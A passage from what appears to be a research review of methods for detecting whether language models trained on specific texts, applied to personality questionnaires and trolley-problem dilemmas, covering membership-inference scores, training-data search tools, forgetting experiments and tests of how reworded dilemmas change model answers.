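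Most value items are shorter than any text in these comparisons. A BFI phrase has at most 7 words, or 13 with the stem, and the PVQ's portraits have roughly 10 to 25. Nobody seems to have tested these scores on texts of ten words, but there is no reason to expect them to work better than they do at 32 words. Dilemmas are longer. The trolley text used earlier to illustrate completion tests has 50 words, and fuller versions have more than 100, which is in the middle of the tested range.

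### Near-chance results on texts from the same period

WikiMIA has the same weakness as Hallinan's comparison of old and new Wikipedia articles. Its members and non-members differ in date, so the newer pages may be hard to predict simply because their names and topics are new.

Duan and colleagues removed this difference. They tested models from the Pythia family, which were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection with a held-out test set. They drew members from the training set and non-members from the test set, so both covered the same sources and dates. They used documents of more than 100 words and cut them to at most 200 words.

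The scores barely distinguished members from non-members. The first two columns of results below show the AUCs for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. For the last column, the researchers replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members.

| Score | Whole Pile | Wikipedia, same period | Wikipedia, newer non-members |
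|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Loss relative to a reference model | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Loss relative to compressed length | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The model and the members are the same in both Wikipedia columns, so the improvement must come from the choice of non-members. This result led researchers to reinterpret much of the earlier success at detecting training data as detection of older text. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) also reports weak results for Min-K% on a random split of the Pile, and suggests that unseen texts may contain more improbable words only when they come from a later period.

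Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. One is that developers usually train large models for only about one pass over an enormous collection of text, which leaves little trace of any single document. When the researchers tested models trained for several passes over the same data, the AUC rose with each pass. This is mildly encouraging for testing famous items, which may appear on hundreds of pages in the training data.

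The other explanation is that non-members overlap with the training data. In the Wikipedia test texts, over 30% of seven-word runs also occurred there. When Duan's group kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of Min-K% on biomedical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.79. Questionnaires are a difficult case because a new item can overlap almost entirely with an existing one. "I see myself as someone who tends to be patient" shares nine of its ten words with item 21. Such close matches are the most suitable controls for a questionnaire item, but also the hardest to tell apart from it.

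Tiny edits also change the scores sharply. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in a member with another random token and set the cutoff to flag 10% of non-members. The mean loss then flagged none of the edited members, and the reference-based score flagged fewer than 1%. An out-of-place word is an extreme edit, but the scores also did poorly with milder ones. When the researchers replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the mean loss flagged about 2.5% of the edited texts, still below the 10% rate for real non-members. Testing a model on one version of the trolley problem when it trained on another could easily give a false negative.

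### Telling old text from new without a model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate member texts from non-member texts without using the model. This should be impossible if the two groups differ only in membership.

On WikiMIA, Das and colleagues looked for dates in each text and guessed "member" if none was later than 2022. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published method, Min-K%++. A simple classifier based only on which words occur in a text identified 94.7%. On the book passages that Shi's group had used with GPT-3, the same kind of classifier reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for Min-K%. Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight datasets they examined. Word use differed even between papers from consecutive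 months. Terms such as "GPT-4" were about 25 times as likely to appear in papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, as in papers from February.

Meeus and colleagues ran a similar word-based classifier on six datasets and reached the same conclusion. Both groups showed that these datasets can't be used to determine whether the scores detect membership, because a score can succeed on them by picking up differences in language.

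Researchers still use WikiMIA despite the date difference between its members and non-members. *Gap-K%* (2026), which introduces another score of this kind, reports results on both WikiMIA and the harder benchmark from Duan's group. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that Min-K% found an average of 17% of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5%, and Min-K%++ found about 16%, even with the help of the date difference.

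A study of moral dilemmas could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a researcher finds that a model has lower loss on classic trolley problems than on new dilemmas about self-driving cars and chatbots. The difference may have nothing to do with memorization, because the new dilemmas contain newer words. Researchers can check for this before testing any model by training a word-based classifier to distinguish the two sets. If it succeeds, the controls need rewriting. The classifier's accuracy will be uncertain with only a few dozen items, so it would also help to ask people which items they think are the originals.

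### Training hundreds of models for comparison

The scores above are cheap approximations of a stronger method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). It compares models that trained on a text with otherwise similar models that did not:

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection of texts. For any given text, about half the models will have trained on it.
2. Measure the text's loss in every reference model. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the text and another to the rest.
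3. Measure the loss in the model under investigation, and calculate how much more likely that value is under the first curve than under the second.

This method compares each text only with itself, which removes the problem of easy and hard texts, but it requires training the reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test how well the method works on language models.

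With 128 reference models and a single pass through the training data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on model size. That is clearly better than chance but modest for a method with such ideal controls. Doubling the number of reference models barely helped. Hayes and colleagues conclude that methods that use less compute can't be expected to do better in the same setting.

Repetition made membership much easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, two passes through half the data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.80 after ten passes. This suggests that famous items should be easier to detect than the average web page, though copies on different pages, surrounded by different text, may not have the same effect as repeated passes over one page.

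Results for single texts were unstable. Many training texts had close to a 50% chance of being flagged as members, and the result could flip when the researchers changed the random order of the training data. The texts the method detected most reliably tended to be longer. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise concludes that LiRA is better at ranking texts by how exposed they seem than at identifying individual members.

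Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the model could recite the texts with the highest scores. Of the top 1,000, 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each member and calculated the probability of the next 50. Even the easiest member to extract would have required over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A completion test would have detected none of these members, so the two kinds of test can give different results for the same text and both be correct.

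LiRA is infeasible for a commercial model. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the cost of training dozens of matching models as prohibitive for large modern systems. To test for the BFI, half of those models would also have to train on web data containing no copies of the questionnaire.

### Pooling the items of a questionnaire

A researcher can get strong evidence of whether a model trained on the BFI by combining weak evidence from many items, without reaching a verdict on each one. In the calculation above, one ten-token item gave an AUC of 0.57. Under the same assumptions, 44 such items, with 440 tokens in total, give an AUC of 0.88.

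Pooling items averages out noise but can't correct a bias they all share. If a questionnaire consists of plain, predictable sentences, its average loss will be low however many items it has. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with whole datasets. With one score per dataset, mean loss and Min-K% separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones with AUCs of only 0.76 and 0.79.

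Their own method, CoDeC, uses the model as its own control:

1. Measure the average log-probability of an item on its own.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Repeat this for every item. The dataset's score is the percentage of items that became less probable.

If the dataset is new to the model, the extra example shows it the style and subject, and most items become easier to predict. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example teaches it little and may disrupt the memorized sequence. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous.

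CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999. That figure is open to Das and Meeus's objection, because the seen datasets were collections like Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included recent news and a computer's system log. Two other results are more convincing. When the researchers trained models on a dataset, its CoDeC score rose above 90%, and this comparison uses the same texts before and after training. For one Qwen 2.5 model, the score was 100% on the training questions of a mathematics benchmark and 27% on its test questions. Qwen's developers had deliberately trained on the training questions and removed close matches to the test questions.

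However, a high score doesn't prove that the model trained on the exact items. After the researchers trained a model on some MMLU questions, the score was also high for MMLU questions left out of the training. A model trained on many personality tests might therefore get a high score on a new one. Such a score would be evidence of training on similar tests, not of memorizing the BFI.

CoDeC would also need changes to work on short items. It ignores the first ten tokens of each text to avoid effects from the switch between texts. In the worked example, that leaves nothing to score. A dataset of near-identical texts also scores 0 whether or not the model trained on it, because the example placed before each text already makes its wording predictable. BFI items partly have this problem when they include their stem. For books and articles, Zawalski and colleagues used pieces of 600 characters,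 but all 44 BFI phrases together would fill only about two of those.

Scores are also less precise when a questionnaire has few items. The researchers found that scores become stable at around 100 examples. Each item counts as either a rise or a fall, so the usual formula for percentages gives the uncertainty. For a score near 80%, the 95% margin is about ±8 percentage points with 100 items, ±12 with the BFI's 44 and ±16 with the 24 SD-3 items that Han and colleagues listed. A BFI score of 80% could therefore reflect a true value anywhere from 68% to 92%, which covers most of the ambiguous range. If all 44 items became less probable, though, the true value would almost certainly be above 90%. These margins assume that items behave independently, which is optimistic when several measure the same trait in similar words.

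Pairing each original item with a newly written one would probably work better. The researcher matches the two for length, sentence structure and how common their words are, subtracts the original's loss from the new item's, and tests whether the average difference is greater than zero. With 44 pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, while with 24 pairs the difference has to be about 0.6 for the same chance. It is unknown whether training on the BFI produces a difference that large, but measuring it would take little effort.

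Pooling helps much less with a single famous dilemma. A researcher could pool the trolley problem with other classic dilemmas, but a positive result would then apply to the set as a whole and might come entirely from the other dilemmas.

### Chat-tuned models and missing probabilities

Kaneko's score is the only one here that can be computed when a service returns only text. Min-K%++ requires more model output than the other probability scores, because *μ* and *σ* depend on the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* notes that closed models such as GPT-3 don't provide probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

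Even when the probabilities are available, chat tuning can make them misleading. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B had a CoDeC score above 99% on every dataset that Zawalski and colleagues tried. The developers had optimized the model so heavily for chat and reasoning that it kept predicting that the text would end and a dialogue would begin. Its confidence fell even when the preceding text was identical to the text it had to predict. If someone had tested this model only on the BFI, the score would have looked like overwhelming evidence of contamination.

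Such extreme cases may be rare, since the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B received similar scores. The base model is still the safer choice for these tests when developers publish one, although the published values study probably tested the chat-tuned version. Closed models can only be tested with methods that sample text, and Kaneko's method had an average AUC of 0.55 on 32-word texts.

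## Experiments in which the training text is known

The developers of a few language models published the training text, so researchers can look up whether it contains an item instead of having to infer this, as they do for most models. The OLMo 2 models were trained mainly on a public collection called OLMo-mix-1124, and the Pythia models on the Pile. Researchers can count how often a sentence occurs in these collections and check whether a model's behavior depends on the count. They can also insert their own texts into the training data and measure what the model retains.

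### Looking up an item

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search tool that counts exact copies of any word sequence in trillions of tokens. The tool keeps a list of every position in the collection, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "a runaway trolley" are next to each other in this list, so the tool can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens.

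Anyone can query the tool online. The documentation, infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, gives the example of "University of Washington", which occurs 2,349,754 times in a public collection called RedPajama. To look up a questionnaire item or a sentence from a trolley problem, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Choose the index that covers the model's own training text, such as OLMo-mix for OLMo 2.
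2. Search for a sentence that is certain to be there. If the count is zero, stop.
3. Search for the item, or for a distinctive piece of it if it is long.
4. Repeat the search with other punctuation and capitals, and with and without the stem.
5. Open some of the matching documents to see whether they are questionnaires, philosophy pages or something unrelated.

The second step is necessary because a search also returns zero matches when the index is offline or overloaded, and this looks the same as a true zero. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) began every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and saved results only if the tool found it.

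A positive count is a minimum because the tool counts only identical sequences of tokens, which excludes copies with a curly quotation mark, a different comma or a line break in another place. Longer texts are more likely to contain such a difference. Nik Khah extended passages from novels word by word and found that most kept their count up to 40 words, but some lost most of it after 25, and one fell to zero within ten. A paragraph of 140 words typically had a count of zero even though the collection contained the book many times. It would therefore be better to search for a piece of the 50-word trolley text used earlier, such as "will kill a lone painter who is touching up a signal box".

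Questionnaire phrases are so short that searching for one also returns unrelated sentences, but infini-gram can search for two phrases that occur within 100 tokens of each other. A search for "Is talkative" near "Tends to find fault with others", the second item of the BFI, would return little besides the questionnaire. If either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, however, the tool estimates the count from a random subset, and the estimate can be zero even when the phrases do occur near each other.

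Infini-gram also matches only whole tokens. Many tokenizers use one token for a word that follows a space and another for the same word at the start of a line, where questionnaires usually print their items, so a search could miss those copies. Infini-gram mini, a related tool, avoids this problem by comparing individual characters, though it treats capital and lowercase letters as different. According to its *API Endpoint* page, it covers the Pile, seven monthly snapshots from 2025 of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and the web collection that makes up most of OLMo-mix.

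None of this shows what GPT-5, Claude or Gemini trained on, because their developers keep the training text secret. A search of Common Crawl can show that a questionnaire was on thousands of public pages, but the developer may have filtered those pages out. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) note in *Mosaic Memory* that many developers also remove exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. The full list of BFI items is much longer than that, so a training set could contain far fewer copies of it than the web does.

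### Novels and famous lines

Nik Khah used infini-gram to find out how many copies of a sentence it takes to detectably affect a model's loss. The test sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from six novels, including *Moby Dick*, *Dracula* and *The Great Gatsby*. The study didn't look up any value items. It took sentences from the middle of each book because famous opening lines had made detection look too easy in a first attempt, which reached an AUC of 0.90 from loss alone.

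Two samples together contained 747 of these mid-book sentences, which typically had tens of copies each in OLMo-mix. A separate set of 12 famous lines, from sources such as *Hamlet*, the Gettysburg Address and the openings of well-known novels, had a median of 1,192 copies.

Most of the non-members were one-word edits. Nik Khah replaced a word with a near-synonym of the same style, such as "house" with "cottage", and kept the new sentence only if OLMo-mix contained no copy of it. Two of the 12 edited famous lines failed this check because other people had already written them.

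The first experiment classified a sentence as a member if it had a low mean loss under the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion parameters. For the mid-book sentences, it used the first sample, which had 162 members and 115 non-members.

| Members | Copies in OLMo-mix | Non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-book sentences | 1 to 9 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.66 |
| Mid-book sentences | 10 to 99 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.59 |
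| Mid-book sentences | 100 to 999 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.57 |
| All mid-book sentences | 1 to 999 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.60 |
| Famous lines | Median 1,192 | One-word edits | 0.83 |
| Famous lines | Median 1,192 | Newly written modern prose | 0.94 |

If loss reflected memorization, the AUC should rise with the number of copies. It falls slightly among the mid-book sentences, though the differences are within the margin of error, and only the famous lines have a clearly higher AUC.

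The last two rows use the same model and the same famous lines, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.94 comes from the choice of non-members. The modern sentences differ from *Hamlet* in style as well as in membership. With so few sentences, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the earlier finding that detectors often pick up differences in language instead of membership.

### One sentence, two models

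Comparing different sentences always leaves the possibility that some are simply easier to predict. Nik Khah's main experiment avoids this by comparing two models on the same sentence. OLMo-mix and the Pile contain quite different numbers of copies of any given sentence. One sentence from *Moby Dick*, for example, appeared about a hundred times in OLMo-mix and about ten times in the Pile. If exposure lowers loss, OLMo 2 should find that sentence easier than Pythia does. The test works as follows:

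1. For each sentence, subtract its loss under a Pythia model from its loss under an OLMo 2 model of similar size.
2. Take the logarithms of its counts in the two collections and subtract the Pile's from OLMo-mix's.
3. Within each novel, check whether the loss difference falls as the count difference rises.

The comparison is within each novel because one family of models may be better at predicting a particular author. For example, OLMo 2 might predict Melville's prose better than Pythia does for reasons unrelated to copies of *Moby Dick* in the training text.

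The effect was tiny. For models with about seven billion parameters, the rank correlation was -0.08, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. That accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the loss differences. A correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so the effect is probably real. For models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the correlation was -0.07 and not statistically significant.

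Comparing whole novels gave a correlation of -0.94 for the smaller pair of models and -0.49 for the larger pair. Two things weaken this as evidence of memorization: there were only six novels, and larger models usually memorize more, so the larger pair should have shown the stronger correlation. Nik Khah concludes that the pattern more likely reflects how well each model family predicts certain authors.

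The within-novel correlation may understate the effect of exposure. Counts of exact matches miss copies that differ by even a comma, and such errors tend to push a correlation towards zero.

### Why models prefer the author's word

In more than 90% of pairs, the model assigned a higher probability to the original text than to a copy with a one-word edit. The original's loss was typically 0.4 lower per token, which makes each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average.

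This gap is easy to mistake for memorization, but it was about the same for sentences with one copy in the training text as for sentences with hundreds. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and a model that has learned English usage well prefers it to "rather a week" whether or not it has memorized the book. A membership test based on these pairs would appear to be over 90% accurate while mostly detecting good word choice.

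The same preference would distort a quiz in which a model must pick a questionnaire's original wording from a set that includes altered copies, because questionnaire writers also choose their words carefully, often after testing many versions on people.

Memory seems to play a part above a thousand copies. For the famous lines, the gap grew from 0.55 in the one-billion-parameter model to 0.79 at seven billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. It grew less for the mid-book sentences. Larger models memorize more, so one would expect this pattern if they had memorized the famous lines.

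### Exposure or fame?

These results show why exposure is hard to detect from loss. Exposure has a strong effect on loss only for sentences with roughly a thousand copies or more. Sentences that common are famous, and they appear often in every large collection. All 12 famous lines were more frequent in OLMo-mix than in the Pile, by similar factors, so there is too little variation for the two-model comparison to show whether low loss comes from the copies or from whatever made people repeat the line, such as a simple and memorable rhythm. For ordinary sentences, the two collections differ enough to separate exposure from other causes, but the effect of exposure is barely detectable.

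A well-known trolley text is likely to count as famous. Its fame matters little when testing whether a model has encountered the trolley problem at all, since it almost certainly has, but it does matter when a researcher uses low loss as evidence that the model has memorized a particular wording.

Comparing models of different sizes might help separate the effect of repeated copies from that of fame. Nik Khah pooled the originals and their edits and found that the gap grew with the number of copies at 13 billion parameters (rank correlation 0.21, *p* = 0.04), but not in the two smaller models. All three models were trained on the same famous lines, so fame alone can't explain why only the largest shows this relationship. But only one of the three results is significant, and it depends heavily on 12 sentences.

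Nik Khah lists further limits. The largest models ran at reduced numerical precision to fit on the available hardware, which adds noise to their losses and may hide an effect of model size. The text is English literary prose. The OLMo 2 counts omit a short final training stage on other material. (Infini-gram's indexes named after the finished OLMo 2 chat models contain over 82 million more documents than OLMo-mix and presumably include the later stages.) The study also relied on copies already in the training data, so it could not vary the number of copies at random.

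### When the model trained on a variant

Slightly altered copies contribute to memorization almost as much as exact ones. Shilov and colleagues inserted artificial sequences of 100 tokens into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on those books. With ten exact copies of each sequence, a membership test reached an AUC of 0.90. With one exact copy and nine in which four tokens had changed, it reached 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Even when about a third of the tokens had changed, the AUC was 0.68. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the published version of this research, copies with 10% of their content changed kept 60% to 80% of the effect.

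Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied what this does to membership tests. They call the variants of a text its *family*, and distinguish four situations:

| | No variants in the training text | Variants in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact text absent** | Neither | Variants only |
| **Exact text present** | Exact text only | Both |

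Researchers usually set a membership test's cutoff by comparing the two situations on the left. If the model trained only on variants of a text, the correct answer to "was this exact text in the training data?" is no, but nobody has checked how the test behaves in that case.

Liu and colleagues checked this with 256-token passages from CC-News, a collection of news articles. Newspapers often reprint agency reports with small changes, so 200 of the passages had natural variants, while 100 others had none. The researchers further trained 128 copies of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each copy trained on a random selection of the exact passages, and half the copies also trained on the variants. The researchers then applied LiRA, which compares models trained with and without a text, and set its cutoffs to give 1% false positives when no variants were present.

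When the models had trained on variants of the passages but not on the passages themselves, the test labeled 99.70% of the passages as part of the training text. Min-K% and Min-K%++ failed in the same way, flagging 97% and 82% at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The problem did not occur for passages without variants.

Liu and colleagues applied standard filtering, removing every family whose closest variant was at least 80% similar, and trained the models again. At the 5% cutoff, the test still flagged between 92% and 99% of the passages whose remaining variants were less similar.

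Paraphrases gave very different results. A language model rewrote each passage so that it kept the facts but shared almost no runs of five words with the original. After training on eight such paraphrases, the same score falsely flagged 10% of the passages at a nominal rate of 5%, compared with 88% after training on natural variants. So the test responds mainly to shared wording and hardly at all to shared meaning. That may change with repetition. In another experiment, a smaller model trained on paraphrases for several passes, and their presence could then be detected from its loss with an AUC of 0.89.

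When the exact passage was absent from the training text, the loss detected training on its variants with an AUC of 0.98. When variants were present, the loss was less reliable for detecting whether the exact passage was there too, with an AUC of 0.75. Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers report exposure to the family of the passage and its variants, and make no claim about the exact text unless they can rule out variants.

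### The trolley problem as a family

The many retellings of the trolley problem form a very large family of this kind, ranging from word-for-word copies to stories told from scratch.

A copy can escape a filter with very few changes. Liu and colleagues measured similarity as the number of five-token runs that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct runs in both texts combined. Suppose someone changes one word in the middle of the 50-word trolley text, and we count words instead of tokens. Each version has 46 five-word runs, and they share 41. Together they contain 51 distinct runs, so the similarity is 41/51, or 0.80, and the filter would just catch the copy. Changing two words far apart reduces the similarity to 36/56, or 0.64, and the filter would miss the copy. Developers also tend to compare whole documents, so a filter would usually miss an unchanged trolley paragraph quoted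 in two otherwise different essays.

In a study of moral dilemmas, a high membership score, like a successful completion, can't show which version of a dilemma the model trained on.

Second, as with questionnaire items, a new trolley text similar enough to be a fair control may be as easy to predict as the original. A control that shares less wording avoids this problem but introduces the differences in style that raised Nik Khah's AUC from 0.83 to 0.94.

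Third, loose retellings, like the paraphrased news passages, may leave little trace in the model's loss on the one version in the test.

Questionnaires have fewer variants than moral dilemmas. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) appears with and without its stem, in a shortened form, and alongside other inventories with similar phrases. Because its wording is fixed, its variants are easier to list and search for than those of a dilemma.

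### How much a model forgets

A count shows that an item was in the training text, but the model may have forgotten it by the end of training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured this forgetting with multiple-choice questions from seven ability benchmarks. They inserted some of the questions, with their correct answers, into the training text between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 others out. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures the effect of contamination.

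Training on test questions can greatly raise a model's score on them. One model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49% of the questions it had not seen, 65% of those it had trained on four times, and 96% of those it had trained on 144 times. It had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the influential Chinchilla analysis recommends for a given computing budget. Developers now often train on many more tokens per parameter.

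To study forgetting, the researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters and inserted all the copies early, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. After another 12.5 billion tokens of other text, the accuracy difference had disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies. In a second experiment, they inserted questions four times into the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the OLMo series. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of the gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

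Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a common training technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. The share of an early update that directly remains after many steps is the product of

1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

over all those steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, each step keeps 99.997% of the update, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this. Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This is an extrapolation, since they had no way to test a model of that size.

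A later replication suggests that forgetting may be incomplete. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a larger OLMo 2 model. After a comparable amount of further training, a small but statistically significant effect remained for questions with 144 copies. This result is hard to interpret because they also found an effect for questions with 4 copies but none for those with 12 or 36. They suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty, and such a difference could also explain the effect for questions with 144 copies.

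Forgetting probably matters least for famous items. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly throughout training. Copies of the trolley problem or the BFI come from many web pages, so they are likely to be spread out too. A model that forgets an early copy will soon be trained on another. More training text also means more copies of anything common on the web, whereas in the experiments the number of copies stayed fixed as the amount of other text grew.

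An obscure questionnaire, such as the Lithuanian scales that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used, matches the experiments better because a model could easily have trained on it once or twice and retained nothing.

### How close this comes to value items

| Study | Largest model | Texts | How the copies got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nik Khah | 13 billion parameters | Sentences of 10 to 16 words from novels, and famous lines | Already in the training text |
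| Liu and colleagues | 2.8 billion | News passages of 256 tokens | Inserted in additional training |
| Bordt and colleagues | 7 billion | Benchmark questions with answers | Inserted during ordinary training |

Nik Khah's sentences are the closest in length to value items. Their style is much less similar, since "Is talkative" has few of the unusual word choices that make a line from *Moby Dick* recognizable. The news passages are far longer than a questionnaire item, and the models were trained on them at the very end, with little time to forget them. The 99.70% figure therefore probably overstates the effect of seeing a few variants of a short item in the middle of training. A very large number of variants could make up for the shorter length and earlier position.

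The models are also small by current standards. The results for the GPT-5 family in Han's survey showed that size matters for questionnaires, so faint signs of memorization at 13 billion parameters are weak evidence about what a much larger model has memorized. None of the three studies tested how later chat tuning affects what a model has memorized.

An experiment with value items would be feasible. A researcher could write a new questionnaire and several new dilemmas, insert some of the items into the training text of an open model 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, in exact and reworded copies, and leave out the rest. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for adding such texts to the training data of OLMo models. They also showed that ten experiments can share one training run, and its cost, while changing less than 2% of its text. The researcher could test the model with completion prompts,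 items with keywords blanked out and items in shuffled order, measure its token loss, and record what share of the inserted items each test detects at each number of copies.

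## How answers change when a famous dilemma is reworded

A recall test can show that a model has retained an item's wording, but not that this memory affects its answers. To test for that effect, a researcher can alter the item and see whether the answer changes, as in the study of altered riddles. There are two ways to alter a moral dilemma. If the researcher rewords it but keeps the morally relevant facts, a changed answer suggests that the model was relying on memory. If the researcher changes those facts but keeps most of the familiar wording, memory is the likelier explanation when the answer stays the same.

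A *surface edit* changes a dilemma's wording without changing anything morally relevant. In the trolley text used earlier, the lever could become a button and the painter a gardener. A model that weighs the situation should give the same answer, but one that relies on the familiar wording may not. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) produced such edits by having a language model change a single irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day.

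A *meaning edit* changes a detail that matters to the dilemma while keeping almost all the words. For example, if the five workers "can hear" the trolley coming, instead of "cannot hear" it, they can presumably step aside, and there is little reason to kill anyone. A model that weighs the situation should now change its answer, unlike one that recalls a stock answer.

But memory is only one of several things that could determine an answer, and each predicts its own pattern:

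| What determines the answer | After a surface edit | After a meaning edit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tied to the familiar wording | May change | Stays |
| The usual answer to this type of dilemma | Stays | Stays if the story still looks like the same type |
| The morally relevant details | Stays | Changes |
| Incidental features of the prompt | May change | May change |
| A fixed preference for one option | Stays | Stays |

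It therefore helps to use both kinds of edit. A *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind recommends this for tests of moral competence, according to the university news site UAB Reporter (2026). For example, lying to a spouse is usually acceptable as part of a surprise party, but whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test would check whether a model treats these two details differently.

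### From the trolley to the runway

Schelb and colleagues gave 15 models three versions of the trolley problem. The first follows Thomson's text closely, including the steep valley and a joke in which "Mrs. Foot" has arranged for a workman to be on the spur. It asks whether turning the trolley is morally permissible. The second drops Mrs. Foot and asks the model to choose between doing nothing and turning the trolley.

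In the third, the model is an air traffic controller at an airport with one runway. It has already given permission for an emergency landing to a light aircraft with only the pilot on board. Then a passenger plane carrying five people also needs to land, and whichever plane has to wait will crash. The model can do nothing or revoke the light aircraft's permission.

Each model answered each version 250 times, posing as survey participants with different names. These are the results for eight of the models:

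| Model | Turning is permissible | Turns the trolley | Revokes the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8% | 30.4% | 100% |

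GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B gave almost certain answers to the trolley version and much less certain answers to the aircraft version, as one would expect if they relied on memory tied to the familiar wording. Schelb and colleagues call the two versions equivalent, but they differ in more than wording. The controller has to take back a permission that the pilot is relying on, and someone who would turn the trolley could reasonably refuse to do that. Foot's distinction, however, makes intervening easier to justify in the aircraft version, since the controller is choosing whom to help and the trolley driver is choosing whom to kill. A model that answers the two versions differently therefore isn't necessarily inconsistent.

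The order of the options also changed, with acting as option 1 ("Yes") in the moral question and option 2 in the other two versions. A model that leans towards option 2 would rarely call turning the trolley permissible but would often turn it, as Qwen 2.5 7B did. The group's experiment with reversed answer options showed that order can have an effect this large. Prompt sensitivity could therefore plausibly explain many of the differences, even if the models had not memorized the trolley problem.

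Exposure alone also doesn't easily explain the answers of the two larger Qwen models. Their developers probably trained them on much the same text, since they belong to the same family, but the 32-billion-parameter model always revoked the permission and the 72-billion-parameter model did so less than half the time. The larger model may have memorized more, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Llama 3.1 70B chose to act in every run of all three versions. This doesn't rule out memory either, because the model may have recognized the genre and given the usual answer. A meaning edit, such as putting five people in the light aircraft and one in the passenger plane, would be more informative. Llama should then leave the permission in place. If it still revoked the permission every time, it would be following a pattern rather than comparing how many people were on each plane.

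### The trolley problem by name and by description

More recent experiments edit the trolley problem itself. They follow up on a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, which asked models, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" The prompt didn't describe the scenario, so the models had to recall it. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5% of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in 99.2%. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that as ChatGPT's logical abilities grew, it had become more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater total benefit.

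Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and varied the prompt. One version described the scenario instead of naming it. Another kept the name but asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. A third asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and offered the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". Each model answered each version 100 times. The table gives the percentage of answers in favor of pulling:

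| Model | Named, "Should I?" | Described, "Should I?" | Named, "Is it permissible?" | Named, "Should I NOT?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
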